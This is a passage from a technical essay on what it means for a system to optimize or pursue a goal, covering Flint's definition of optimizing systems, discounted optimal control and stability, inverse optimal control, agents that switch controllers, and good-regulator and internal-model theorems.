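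A ball in a valley is also an optimizing system, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. Flint then adds a robot whose task is to make sure the ball gets there. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, gravity alone leaves the ball stuck behind it, but the robot can lift the ball over. The ball and robot together have the same target as the ball alone but can absorb more kinds of disturbance, so Flint regards them as a stronger case of optimization and treats the difference as one of degree. The robot also introduces new weaknesses, since changing a single bit in its memory might disable it, or reverse a sign in its code so that it carries the ball to the highest point.

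A satellite fails the test because, after a push, it follows a slightly different orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one. Like the frictionless pendulum, it is stable but does not converge. Billiard balls bouncing around a table fail too, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. Excluding them is a strength of the definition. *Defining optimization*, a page by researchers looking for a formal definition, discusses the worry that whatever a system ends up doing could count as its target. Flint can reply that the balls' final layout was not a target, because a nudge would have produced a different one.

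A tree meets Flint's definition of an optimizing system. Flint imagines a sealed region of soil and air with one tree in it. The target set contains every arrangement in which the tree has reached its full size, and the basin contains every arrangement with a living tree, including a seed. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final arrangement, but the tree still tends to grow to full size. Many trees will sprout again even after being cut down at the base.

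The definition also excludes a capped bottle of water. If someone puts a molecule of the water outside the bottle, the molecule doesn't go back in. The basin is no larger than the target, so the system doesn't evolve towards the target from any state outside it.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint proposes three ways to compare optimizing systems. One is *robustness*, which measures how many dimensions one can disturb the system along, and by how much, without changing its tendency. A self-driving car may cope with being moved to another part of the road, but probably not with changes to the memory that holds its code. The square-root program is robust along one dimension, the current guess.

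*Duality* is the extent to which the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it optimizes. A robot moving a vase divides easily, but a tree doesn't. Even the tree's DNA is hard to single out as the optimizing part, because there is a copy in every cell, damage to a few copies makes little difference, and no copy can do anything without the rest of the cell.

*Retargetability* is how easily a tiny physical change produces an equally robust system with a different target. Changing a few numbers in the robot's memory can make it put the vase somewhere else. No such change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley. The tree is in between, since giving it differently shaped leaves would mean changing the DNA in all its cells. Turning the dial easily retargets the heated room, although someone who wants the room at 20°C must set the dial to 25°C. Making the thermometer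 read five degrees too low has the same effect.

Of these measures, retargetability comes closest to what people usually mean by having a goal, because it distinguishes the robot from the ball even when the ball ends up in the same place either way. It also distinguishes the heated room from the unheated one, whose stable state nobody can change without changing the weather or rebuilding the room. But Flint uses retargetability to compare systems that already meet the definition, so a system can have no retargetability and still count as optimizing.

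*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* applies robustness and retargetability to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. Even there, it is hard to keep the class of optimizing systems narrow. An empty board absorbs small disturbances because many stray groups of live cells die out on their own. If that makes the empty board an optimizing system, then every finite pattern is one too, since each can absorb the same groups.

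Duality, the division of a system into a fragile engine and a world that the engine can change, works as a test for agency in present-day robots but is unlikely to work in general. A well-designed AI system would keep running after losing a server and might repair its own corrupted files, so it would be robust on both sides of the division. Flint accepted this point.

Kenton and colleagues think the proposal has a gap because it doesn't specify which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is the environment. Flint thinks this question often has no answer. A person trying to make money would fail without a liver, but asking whether the liver is the optimizer is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This reply is convincing for livers and trees, but less helpful to someone who has to decide which of several connected programs to switch off.

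One suggested way to recover a boundary is to look at what a part adds. On this definition, an object solves a task if adding it to an environment makes the whole an optimizing system for that task's target. The robot solves the task of getting the ball past the barrier because the valley can't do so without it. The definition is too broad as it stands, because accounting software would count as solving the task of keeping correct accounts if adding it to an office with an accountant made the whole an optimizing system for that target. Its proposer thought that requiring the whole to withstand changes in the people's behaviour might exclude such cases.

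### Objections about the configuration space

One critic argued that the perturbation clause is redundant. If every state in the basin leads to the target, then a push that leaves the system in the basin can't stop it getting there, so the definition reduces to that of an ordinary attractor. This is logically correct, and Flint himself described optimizing systems as dynamical systems with attractors. The clause adds something only if it covers changes to things that the state leaves out. For example, opening a window in the heated room might double the rate of heat loss to 0.2 per hour. The room would then settle at about 13.3°C, but a basin defined only by the room's temperature can't represent this change. Flint's measure of robustness includes such changes, but the definition doesn't specify after which ones the system must still reach the target.

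Another objection is that an observer can make the basin as large as they like. The definition requires the target to be small relative to the basin. Suppose a system has 100 possible states and always ends up in one of them. An observer could add to its description six dummy variables, each with ten possible values, which the dynamics reset to zero after every step. The basin then grows from 100 states to 100 million while the target remains a single state. Measured by the ratio of basin to target, the system is now a million times more powerful, though its only new behavior is resetting the dummy variables.

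The critic who raised this problem suggested choosing the simplest adequate description, but doubted that observers with different ideas of simplicity would agree even approximately. Flint's approach offers a different answer. He insists that a configuration is a physical arrangement of atoms, even when the system is a computer running a program, and an observer can't invent extra atoms. But someone could build a machine that keeps clearing a large memory to zero, and it would have an enormous basin and a tiny target despite doing nothing impressive.

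Counting atoms also creates a harder problem, because entropy tends to increase in a closed system, which means that the system moves towards conditions that more microscopic arrangements can realise. For example, when mushrooms grow from spores in a sealed box of soil, the contents of the box, including the heat given off, end up with more possible arrangements than they had at the start. Counted this way, the target is larger than the starting set, so growing mushrooms do not meet a definition that was meant to cover growing trees. "A full-grown mushroom" is a small target only if one groups arrangements into kinds that people find significant. *Defining optimization* raises a related difficulty about systems whose paths eventually spread over all their possible states, and concludes that optimization can be a temporary property of a path.

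If observers can group arrangements however they like, they can also include cases that Flint excluded. The billiard balls never return to the same layout, but they always come to rest, however they are disturbed along the way. If the state includes their speeds, "all balls at rest" is a tiny set with a very large basin. A satellite low enough to meet some air resistance has a similar target, because it will eventually come down unless it has rockets to maintain its orbit.

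A metal bar with one hot end illustrates the same point. Heat spreads until the temperature is uniform, from almost any starting pattern, and warming one spot only delays the result. Uniformity is one of a vast number of possible temperature patterns, so the bar easily qualifies as an optimizing system if one counts patterns. But if one counts microscopic arrangements, nearly all of them are close to uniform. Flint used this second count to argue that a universe running down to maximum disorder is at most a very weak optimizing system. The same count would rule out the bar, but it would also rule out the mushroom.

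*Defining optimization* accepts that simple attractors are optimizers but focuses on a narrower class, agents. Flint similarly agreed that a black hole placed in a galaxy forms an optimizing system, and that his definition was therefore not yet a good account of agency. This reply is reasonable, but most of the task of distinguishing agents from other optimizers remains. Robustness doesn't distinguish them, because someone can cut a piece off the bar without stopping the heat from spreading, while losing a similar piece might ruin an AI system's computer. One critic proposed adding learning as a criterion, arguing that an agent can steer many different environments without knowing in advance which one it is in.

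The last objection is that the definition leaves out some optimizers. To minimise *x*² − 6*x* + 10, a program can set the derivative, 2*x* − 6, to zero and solve for *x* = 3, without making a guess and improving it. One can treat the computer's physical state at the start as the initial configuration and its state with the answer in memory as the target. But if someone changes the 6 in the derivative to an 8 halfway through, the program returns 4 and nothing corrects the error. By Flint's standard it is not an optimizing system, even though it solves an optimization problem exactly.

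This exclusion fits the rest of the definition, which concerns recovery from disturbance, not how a system finds its answer. It matters for AI because a network can choose an action in a single pass, without revising anything. Such a network does not meet the definition on its own. If it controls a robot that senses its surroundings again after every move, the network, the robot and their surroundings may meet the definition together.

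## Where stability and goal pursuit come apart

In *optimal control*, a branch of control engineering, pursuing a goal can provably coincide with settling into a stable state. Optimal control assigns a cost (a utility with its sign reversed) to each combination of state and action, and looks for the actions that minimize total future cost. If the cost is zero only at a target state, then under fairly mild conditions the best controller also makes that target asymptotically stable. But the result depends on counting later costs as much as immediate ones, and on the goal being a state or set of states in which the system can remain. Agents in general need not satisfy either requirement.

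### When the best controller is stable

Let ℓ(*x*, *u*) be the cost of taking action *u* in state *x*. Let *V*(*x*) be the *optimal cost-to-go*, the smallest total cost that the system can incur from *x* onwards. That total is the cost of the present step plus the optimal cost-to-go from the next state, so under the best action

*V*(next state) = *V*(*x*) − ℓ(*x*, *u*).

Each step lowers *V* by the cost just paid. If every step away from the target costs something, *V* keeps falling until the system gets there, which makes *V* a Lyapunov function. Benahmed, Postoyan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability analysis of optimal control problems with time-dependent costs*, prove a general version that also covers targets consisting of many states, such as a range of temperatures. They need two conditions:

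- *Stabilisability*: some sequence of actions has a finite total cost, and the optimal total shrinks to zero as the starting state approaches the target.
- *Detectability*: the system cannot stay away from the target without eventually paying for it.

A cost that is positive everywhere except at the target and grows with distance from it satisfies the detectability condition. For other costs, Benahmed and colleagues add a correction term to *V*.

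Granzotto (2019), in *Near-optimal control of discrete-time nonlinear systems with stability guarantees*, recalls the control theorist Rudolf Kalman's complaint that engineers assumed "tacitly and incorrectly" that an optimal controller must be stable. Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, give a simple counterexample. The next state is 2*x* + *u*, so the state doubles at every step when the control *u* is zero, and the cost is *u*² alone. The optimal policy is to do nothing, which lets the state grow without bound. Detectability fails because being far from zero adds nothing to the cost. If the designer also requires the state to converge to zero, the optimal policy is *u* = −1.5*x*, which halves the state at each step.

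### An optimal controller that diverges

Suppose the same system has the cost *x*² + *u*², which is zero only when the state and the control are both zero. Both conditions now hold, and the optimal controller is stable without discounting. With a discount factor *g*, a cost incurred *k* steps ahead is multiplied by *g*^*k*. The optimal policy can then be derived in four steps.

1. Because the system is linear and the cost quadratic, *V*(*x*) = *Px*² for some positive number *P*.
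2. The best *u* minimises *x*² + *u*² + *gP*(2*x* + *u*)². Setting the derivative to zero gives *u* = −2*gPx*/(1 + *gP*).
3. The next state is therefore 2*x*/(1 + *gP*).
4. Putting this *u* back into the total gives *P* = 1 + 4*gP*/(1 + *gP*), or *gP*² + (1 − 5*g*)*P* − 1 = 0, which has exactly one positive solution.

With *g* = 0.9, *P* is about 4.16 and the policy is *u* = −1.58*x*. Each step multiplies the state by about 0.42, so a system that starts at 10 goes to 4.2, 1.8 and 0.75. With *g* = 0.2, *P* is about 2.24 and the policy is *u* = −0.62*x*. Each step now multiplies the state by about 1.38, so the system goes from 10 to 13.8, 19.1 and 26.4. At the boundary, the multiplier equals 1, which requires *gP* = 1. Substituting *P* = 1/*g* into the equation gives 2/*g* = 6, so *g* = 1/3.

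Both policies are exactly optimal. When *g* is 0.2, the cost grows by a factor of 1.91 at each step while its weight shrinks by a factor of 5, so the discounted total is finite at 2.24*x*². The best undiscounted policy, *u* = −1.62*x*, would bring the state to zero, but its discounted total would be 3.73*x*² because its control cost is high at the start. The earlier proof of stability fails because discounting changes the equation to *gV*(next state) = *V*(*x*) − ℓ(*x*, *u*). This guarantees that *gV* at the next state is lower than *V* now, but *V* itself can rise, and here it nearly doubles at each step.

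A definition based on stability therefore assigns no goal to the diverging system, even though its controller minimises a cost function centred on zero. The feedback definition does a little better, because the control always pushes towards zero, although too weakly to overcome the doubling. An observer who saw only the state's path would probably conclude that the system was trying to get away from zero.

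Raising the discount factor can destabilize a system. *Discounted LQR* (De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two state variables that is stable without control, but that the optimal controller makes unstable when the discount factor is between 0.02 and 0.12. With a discount factor near zero, the controller hardly acts, and with a larger one it accounts for the later effects of its actions. In between, it acts strongly enough to destabilize the system but gives those effects too little weight. *V* is a Lyapunov function for this system only when the discount factor is at least 0.97, so the usual proof of stability fails for discount factors between 0.12 and 0.97, even though the controlled system is stable there.

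Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017) give the main general result in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*. Under conditions like those above, the discounted system has *semiglobal practical stability*. This means that for any bounded region of starting states and any neighbourhood of the target, however small, a discount factor close enough to 1 ensures that the system ends up in that neighbourhood. The system may never converge to the target itself, though Postoyan and colleagues prove stronger guarantees under stronger assumptions. De Brusse and colleagues note that in the linear case, a discount factor close enough to 1 always gives full stability.

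Random disturbances weaken the guarantee further. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves *recurrence* for systems with such disturbances, meaning roughly that the state keeps returning to a region around the target, though it may leave in between.

These results matter for reinforcement learning because practitioners often choose a discount factor as much to help the algorithm as to represent the task. According to Granzotto, a lower discount factor makes a standard algorithm converge faster but can leave the controlled system unstable.

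### Kalman's inverse problem

In 1964 Kalman asked the converse question: whether every linear controller that stabilises a system is optimal for some quadratic cost function. If every one were, one might hope to infer a system's goal from its stable behaviour.

Whether a stable policy is optimal for some cost depends on which costs one allows. In the doubling system without discounting, if costs have the form *qx*² + *u*² with *q* greater than zero, every optimal policy multiplies the state by a number between 0 and 0.5. The policy *u* = −1.2*x* multiplies it by 0.8, so it is stable but not optimal for any of these costs. Solving the optimality equations for this policy gives *q* = −0.9, which would reward being far from zero.

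Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that this restriction disappears if the cost can also include the product of state and control. Zanon and Bemporad add that every stabilising linear controller is optimal for some cost of this kind that is zero only at the target. The policy *u* = −1.2*x*, which looked too slow to be optimal, is optimal for the cost *x*² + 20(*x* + *u*)². Since *x* + *u* is the change in the state over one step, this cost penalises both distance from zero and fast movement.

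Zanon and Bemporad also prove that the same controller can be optimal for infinitely many costs. In the doubling system, for example, a controller with discount factor 0.9 and cost *x*² + *u*² follows the same policy as one with no discounting and cost 0.58*x*² + *u*², so observing their behavior would not distinguish them. But if the system changed so that the state stayed constant without control, and both controllers recalculated their policies, the first would multiply the state by 0.41 at each step and the second by 0.47.

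Some of this ambiguity remains even without a cross term. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) shows that when a system has fewer controls than state variables, different weights in the cost function can produce the same optimal control. An observer can therefore infer the target from stable behaviour without being able to tell how the system trades distance from it against effort, speed and delay. Those trade-offs are also part of the goal, and predictions about new conditions depend on them.

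### Goals that are not equilibria

One critic of Flint's definition of optimization pointed out another obstacle besides discounting. Stability requires a state in which the system can settle, and a goal may not provide one. For example, someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target speed, because at any speed they will try to go faster.

A natural fix is to use *forward-closed sets*, which a system never leaves once inside. For every speed *c*, the speeds above *c* form such a set, and a traveller who can accelerate without limit eventually enters it. But the diverging controller with *g* = 0.2 passes the same test. For every distance *c*, the states further than *c* from zero form a forward-closed set, and the system enters it from any starting point except zero. The test would imply that the controller's goal is to get away from zero, which is the opposite of what its cost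 function rewards. Replacing the target with an ordering of outcomes, as the critic suggested, handles the traveller correctly but amounts to using a utility function.

In practice a car settles at a top speed, because air resistance grows until it balances the engine. That speed is asymptotically stable, but it is not the driver's goal, and the car would go faster with a bigger engine. Controllers that minimise a running cost, such as money spent, can also settle without a built-in target. *A New Dissipativity Condition for Asymptotic Stability of Discounted Economic MPC* (2021) gives a condition under which such a controller converges to a steady state even when future costs are discounted. That state depends on both the goal and the circumstances, so it changes when the circumstances do.

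Other goals need to be achieved only once. A courier who has delivered a letter has succeeded even if the recipient burns it a minute later. These goals call for *reachability*, which requires the system to enter the target set at some time, from a range of starting states and despite disturbances on the way. Granzotto discusses a suitable cost function, equal to 1 outside the target set and 0 inside it, so that the total is the number of steps spent outside. Reachability works well for booking a flight or winning a game of chess, but it needs a deadline or a comparison with chance because random wandering can also reach a target eventually.

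An optimal policy is not guaranteed to reach its destination either. In *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming*, Bertsekas (2018) studies undiscounted problems with a zero-cost destination that the system never leaves once it arrives, and allows for optimal policies that never reach it. The controller whose only cost is *u*² is an example, because keeping *u* = 0 forever has zero total cost even if the system never arrives.

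Some tasks require an agent to disturb an equilibrium. A pendulum with friction hangs stably, and a robot that has to balance it upright must first swing it further and further from rest. Ordinary stability still describes this task when applied to the closed loop, because the upright position is stable while the robot is running. It doesn't describe a machine that stirs paint to stop the pigment settling, because the paint never comes to rest. A good stirrer does keep the paint within the large set of well-mixed arrangements, so we can use a forward-closed set instead. With a demolition robot, the building and the rubble are both stable without the robot, and the rubble would be just as stable after an earthquake. To connect the rubble with the robot's goal, we need reachability and some evidence that the robot would have knocked the building down from other starting positions.

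Changing instructions call for *tracking*, which means keeping the gap between the state and a moving target small. Suppose a heating loop closes half the gap between a room's temperature and its set point at each step, and someone raises the set point by one degree every step. The gap settles at two degrees, because the loop then closes one degree per step, which offsets the rise. The room's temperature follows the set point without ever reaching it.

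Tracking is harder to apply to a language-model agent. A user who has asked for a hotel may suddenly ask the agent to cancel the trip and book a train home. Benahmed and colleagues handle costs that change over time by adding a clock to the state, but this works only if the changes follow a schedule. Tracking also requires a measure of distance, and it isn't obvious how far a half-finished hotel booking is from a cancelled trip.

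Finally, an agent may move the equilibrium by altering its surroundings or its own controller. The heated room of the previous section, with a set point of 20°C and 0°C outside, settles at 16°C when it loses heat at a rate of 0.1 per hour. If a household robot insulates the walls and halves this rate, the room settles at 17.8°C, and at a rate of 0.01 it settles at 19.5°C. No single state is stable throughout, but performance converges as the gap to the set point shrinks from 4 degrees to 2.2 and then 0.5.

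*Convergence of performance* is the most permissive of these notions, because it allows an agent to rebuild everything as long as its results approach the best attainable. But someone has to choose the measure of performance first. The heater's output also falls as the robot works, from 1.6 to 0.2 degrees per hour, so the same record fits a robot that is trying to save fuel. Convergence can therefore support a claim about the robot's goal only if someone has already proposed that goal on other grounds.

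### Stable learning and stable behaviour

In a learning system, the parameters during training and the behaviour that a given set of parameters produces may each settle or fail to settle.

*Value iteration*, a basic algorithm behind much of reinforcement learning, shows how stability and goal pursuit can differ. It starts with a guess at *V* and repeatedly replaces it with the lowest possible sum of one step's cost and the old guess at the next state. In the doubling system with cost *x*² + *u*² and no discounting, a first guess of zero gives successive values of *P* of 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4.2, which approach a limit of about 4.24. The policies based on these guesses multiply the state by 2, 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.385 at each step. The guesses converge smoothly from the start, yet the first policy lets the state double and the second holds it constant, so stopping at either would give a controller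 that does not bring the state toward zero. *Value iteration with stopping criterion* (2026) examines when the algorithm can stop and still give a policy that is stable and nearly optimal.

Learning can also converge to the wrong *V*. The correct *V* satisfies the *Bellman equation*, which requires *V* at each state to equal the cost of the best step plus *V* at the next state. In the doubling system, the correct solution *P* = 4.24 satisfies this equation, but so does *P* = −0.24. The second solution gives the policy *u* = 0.62*x*, which drives the state away from zero by multiplying it by 2.62 at each step. A negative total cost is impossible when no step has a negative cost, but a learner trained only to make the two sides of the equation equal would have zero error at this solution.

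*Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) proves that this problem grows quickly with the number of state variables. For linear systems with *n* state variables, the Bellman equation has at least (2*n*)!/(*n*!)² solutions, and only one gives both an optimal policy and a stable closed loop. This lower bound is 2 for one variable, 6 for two and 184,756 for ten. The paper also shows that methods based on learning *V* commonly converge to unstable solutions. A training curve that has levelled off is therefore evidence that learning has converged, but not that the trained system is stable.

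Conversely, if a controller's response to the state depends on the product of two parameters, training may keep changing both while the product, and so the behaviour, stays the same.

### Agents that change their own controllers

In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) apply this kind of analysis to AI agents that adjust a control system while it is running. They treat the physical system and the agent as one closed loop. Its state includes the agent's memory, its adjustable parameters, the controller it has selected, the workflow that connects its components, and a "goal descriptor" that determines which cost function it minimises. Outputs from external tools enter the loop after a delay.

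They define agency as authority over these elements during operation, and distinguish five levels:

1. The controller is fixed.
2. The agent adapts its parameters and builds up a memory.
3. It chooses among given strategies or tools.
4. It rearranges the workflow.
5. It revises its objectives and generates new designs.

Under this definition, a thermostat is autonomous because it runs without anyone's help, but it has no agency because it cannot change how it responds to the temperature. The definition ranks systems by what they can alter, not by how well they pursue goals, so an agent that rewrote its objectives at random would be at the top level.

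Changing controllers can cause instability even if each controller works well by itself. Suppose that with its parameters frozen, every controller makes a Lyapunov function shrink at a rate *r*. Adapting the parameters slows this by some amount *a*, and a switch of controller may multiply the value by up to ν, because each controller has its own Lyapunov function. Eslami and Yu prove that the physical state still converges if *r* is greater than *a* and the average time between switches is longer than

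ln ν / (*r* − *a*).

With *r* = 0.5 per hour and ν = 2, an agent that never adapts its parameters must wait about 1.4 hours on average between switches. If adaptation uses 0.3 of the 0.5, the wait rises to about 3.5 hours. If it uses all 0.5, the theorem gives no guarantee, however rarely the agent switches. An agent that reconsiders its approach at every step can make the whole system unstable by always choosing the controller that looks best at the moment, even if each choice is reasonable on its own.

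Delays reduce the margin in the same way. The relevant delay is the total time spent sensing, reasoning, calling tools and replanning, so a slow tool call affects stability as well as convenience. Eslami and Yu combine these effects in a "stability budget", in which adaptation, delay, switching and redesign all draw on the same rate *r*. If different agents are responsible for different parts of the system, none of them can check the budget alone.

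One remedy is *hysteresis*, which makes an agent wait for a large enough change before it switches. A thermostat does this if it turns the heater on at 19°C and off at 21°C. If the room's temperature never changes by more than 4 degrees an hour, the switches must be at least half an hour apart.

The results give sufficient conditions, so a system that fails them may still be stable. The conditions also depend on numbers that Eslami and Yu acknowledge may be hard to obtain for a large language model, such as how strongly a change in its parameters affects the Lyapunov function. Their model includes a term for ambiguity in instructions, but the analysis sets it to zero.

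The treatment of goals is more restrictive than the five levels suggest. In the theorem on adaptation and switching, the physical state converges to one fixed point whichever controller is active, so all the controllers must share a target. In the theorem that covers the whole budget, the parameters and the goal descriptor also converge to fixed values, so its conclusion cannot hold for an agent that keeps moving on to new goals.

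The conditions of this larger theorem also conflict with one another. The Lyapunov function has to be at least proportional to the squared size of the whole state, including the parameters and the goal descriptor. It also has to keep shrinking at a steady rate while these are frozen. If they are frozen anywhere except zero, the function has a positive minimum, so it cannot keep shrinking. Taken literally, then, the theorem covers no agent whose parameters or goals vary. A Lyapunov function that measured only the physical state and the memory would avoid the conflict, as the one in the simpler theorem does. But then every goal the agent might adopt would have to lead to the same resting state, and the agent would have to count as a new system each time a user redirected it to another task.

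## Whether a system that reaches its goal must contain a model

Negative feedback and stability describe what a system does, and a system can have both without representing anything. But some researchers in cybernetics and control theory have argued that anything that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them. If they are right, behaviour alone can show that a machine has a *world-model*, a representation of how its environment behaves and how actions change it. Whether they are right depends heavily on what counts as a model.

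### What Conant and Ashby proved

The best-known argument of this kind is a theorem from *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (1970), by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby. In their setting, a system enters a state at random, a regulator chooses a response, and the state and response together determine the outcome. The regulator may also choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. It succeeds if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means giving it the lowest possible *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one outcome is certain.

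Suppose the weather is either cold or mild, and a house has two identical radiators. The house reaches 20°C with one radiator on in cold weather and with both off in mild weather.

1. If the regulator sometimes leaves both radiators off in cold weather, the house is sometimes at 15°C. The regulator could lower the entropy by always choosing the response that leads to the more common temperature. Under the most successful regulator, therefore, each state leads to a single outcome.
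2. Several responses may lead to that outcome. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between the radiators keeps the house at 20°C just as well as one that always uses the left radiator. Conant and Ashby call this kind of regulator unnecessarily complex. Once they set such regulators aside, the state alone determines the response.

Conant and Ashby call the simpler regulator a model because its responses correspond to the system's states. But the coin-tossing regulator is just as good and is not a model in this sense. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem therefore does not establish the claim in its title. Conant and Ashby's abstract restricts the result to regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple", but they go on to conclude that making a model is necessary, and that a brain must learn by forming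 models of its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently.

Even for simple regulators, the theorem uses "model" in a very weak sense. Richens and Everitt (2024) note in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the regulator's response could be a trivial function of the system's state. For example, if a cellar stays at 12°C in all weather, a regulator that never does anything counts as a model of it. The theorem also does not cover change over time, so the regulator need not contain any information about what the system will do next.

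### The internal model principle

In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published the *internal model principle*, which applies to systems that change over time. It states that, under certain assumptions, a controller can keep the error at zero against a class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them.

The simplest case is the heated room with a set point of 20°C, which settled at 16°C with a proportional heater and an outside temperature of 0°C. *Integral control* adds a second source of heat, *q*, which grows while the room is too cold, in this example at a rate of 0.06 times the error.

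1. The temperature now changes at the rate d*T*/d*t* = 0.4(20 − *T*) + *q* − 0.1*T*, and *q* changes at the rate d*q*/d*t* = 0.06(20 − *T*).
2. At equilibrium *q* must be constant, which requires *T* = 20. The proportional term is then zero, so *q* must equal the heat loss, 0.1 × 20 = 2 degrees per hour.
3. The room does reach this equilibrium. If it starts at 16°C with *q* = 0, the error after *t* hours is 12e^(−0.2*t*) − 8e^(−0.3*t*). The room is at 17.4°C after five hours, 18.8°C after ten and 19.8°C after twenty.

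The integrator eventually reproduces the disturbance. If it is −10°C outside, the room loses 3 degrees per hour at the set point, and *q* settles at 3. The controller has no outdoor thermometer, but anyone who reads *q* can calculate the outside temperature as 20 − 10*q*.

This has to happen because a controller that responds only to the error receives no input once the error is zero. It must still supply 2 degrees per hour, so something inside it has to maintain that output without input. An integrator with no input holds its output constant, which matches the behavior of a constant disturbance.

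An integrator cannot fully cancel a disturbance that keeps changing. If the outside temperature falls by one degree every hour, *q* has to rise by 0.1 every hour, which requires a permanent error of about 1.7 degrees. A second integrator, fed by the first, would remove this error. To cancel a regular daily cycle, the controller would need an oscillator with a 24-hour period.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) examine the assumptions behind a more general version in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*. In their definition, one system models another if a map takes the states of the second onto those of the first and respects how both change. Letting the modelled system take a step and then applying the map must give the same result as applying the map and then letting the model take a step. The general principle assumes that:

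- the environment runs by itself, unaffected by the controller, and the controller observes the full state of the thing it controls;
- from any starting state, the whole system eventually enters a set of target states and stays there;
- within the target states that the system settles into, the controller's next state depends only on its present state;
- once the system has settled, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

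Without the last assumption, the controller models the whole settled system, including itself. Adding that assumption gives a model of the environment alone, but Baltieri and colleagues find it hard to motivate. They also consider the assumption about the controller's next state strong, because many controllers violate it. For example, a heater that has to hold a room between 19°C and 21°C while people open and close the doors must keep reacting to the temperature even within that range.

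The main obstacle to extending the principle to agents is that most of them are like this heater. They keep observing their surroundings after things have begun to go well, and they have to if those surroundings are partly random. The principle also establishes a model only within the target states, whereas an agent needs to know about bad situations to get out of them. Finally, the match may be only a correlation. Two accurate clocks in different towns model each other in this sense, even though stopping one has no effect on the other.

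Baltieri and colleagues connect the principle with beliefs by proving that whenever a controller has an internal model of this kind, an observer can interpret the controller as a Bayesian reasoner that keeps track of a hidden state. This reasoner is unusual, however, because its conclusions never depend on what it observes.

### A theorem that covers every good regulator

Virgo and colleagues remove most of these assumptions by changing what it means to have a model. They describe an agent by a set of internal states, a rule that gives its action in each state, and a rule that updates the state after each sensor reading. The environment also has a set of states, and a rule that determines its next state and a sensor reading from its current state and the agent's action. The whole system is deterministic and runs in discrete steps.

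An observer chooses a *good set*, the combinations of agent and environment states that count as success. The agent is a *good regulator* if the good set contains a non-empty forward-closed set, which Virgo and colleagues call a *regulating set*. A system that starts in the regulating set never leaves it, so it succeeds forever. Unlike a definition based on attraction, this one does not require the system to recover from any other starting point.

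A thermostat with two internal states, on and off, illustrates the definitions. At each step the room warms by one degree if the thermostat is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then reads the new temperature and switches off at 21°C, switches on at 19°C, and otherwise stays as it was. The good set contains every combination of thermostat state and room temperature in which the temperature is from 19°C to 21°C. Starting from (on, 19), the system goes to (on, 20), (off, 21), (off, 20) and back to (on, 19), so these four combinations form a regulating set.

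An observer can attribute beliefs to the thermostat by listing the temperatures that occur with each of its states in the regulating set. When it is on, it "believes" that the room is at 19°C or 20°C, and when it is off, that the room is at 20°C or 21°C. This assignment is a *consistent belief map* if the beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knows that the room is at 19°C or 20°C, and then heats it, expects 20°C or 21°C. If the thermostat then reads 21°C, it turns off, and 21°C is among the temperatures assigned to "off". If it reads 20°C, it stays on and "believes" 19°C or 20°C, although a person would now know that the room is at 20°C. The definition allows this because beliefs may become vaguer, as if the agent had forgotten something, as long as they never rule out a state that is still possible.

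The observer also assigns goals. For each state of the agent, a *normative map* lists the environment states that would count as success. The agent is a *subjective good regulator* if its beliefs are consistent, if in every state everything it believes possible counts as success, and if in at least one state it believes that something is possible. Theorem 3.4 states that an agent is a good regulator, for a given good set and regulating set, if and only if it is a subjective good regulator under the beliefs and goals derived from those sets. The proof matches the two definitions part by part:

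- the regulating set is forward-closed exactly when the belief map is consistent;
- it is non-empty exactly when some state of the agent has a non-empty set of beliefs;
- it lies inside the good set exactly when everything the agent believes possible counts as success.

The theorem covers all good regulators, including those that cannot fully observe their environment and those that regulate only themselves. An animal that keeps its own temperature steady, for example, can be interpreted as having a model of its surroundings. Virgo and colleagues say that extending the result to random systems is not obvious.

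Because the theorem is so general, the model can be trivial. A doorstop has one internal state, no sensors and no choice of action. If it keeps a door open, the theorem allows an observer to credit it with a model of the door and the room. But the only belief the observer can attribute to it is that the world is somewhere in the regulating set, and that belief never changes. A detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects passes through many internal states, and the corresponding beliefs change as the case progresses. Virgo and colleagues expect many systems of interest to lie between the two, but they offer no measure of how trivial a model is.

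The observer decides where the agent ends, which states count as success (the good set) and which regulating set to use. A different regulating set gives different beliefs for the same machine. Virgo and colleagues nevertheless consider the choice constrained, because whether a set is forward-closed is a fact about the dynamics. But nothing constrains the good set. If it contains every possible combination of states, then every system is a good regulator, including a stone. The belief map is the regulating set written in another form, so it adds no predictions about behaviour.

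### Extracting a world-model from a policy

A competent agent might instead have to contain accurate information about its real environment. Two theorems from Google DeepMind show that this is true of agents that succeed at a wide range of tasks. In these theorems, a *world model* is a set of probabilities that describe how the environment works. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers also apply the term to video generators and learned simulators, among other things.

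Richens and Everitt consider agents that make a single decision in a *causal influence diagram*, a causal graph whose variables are marked as decisions, utilities or chance events. The utility function is known, and the decision does not affect the chance variables on which the utility depends. The agent must cope with *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value, for example by fixing it, shifting it or flipping it from yes to no. Testers can also apply interventions with chosen probabilities and hide some of the agent's observations. The agent knows which change is in force. Its *regret*, the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible decision, must never exceed δ.

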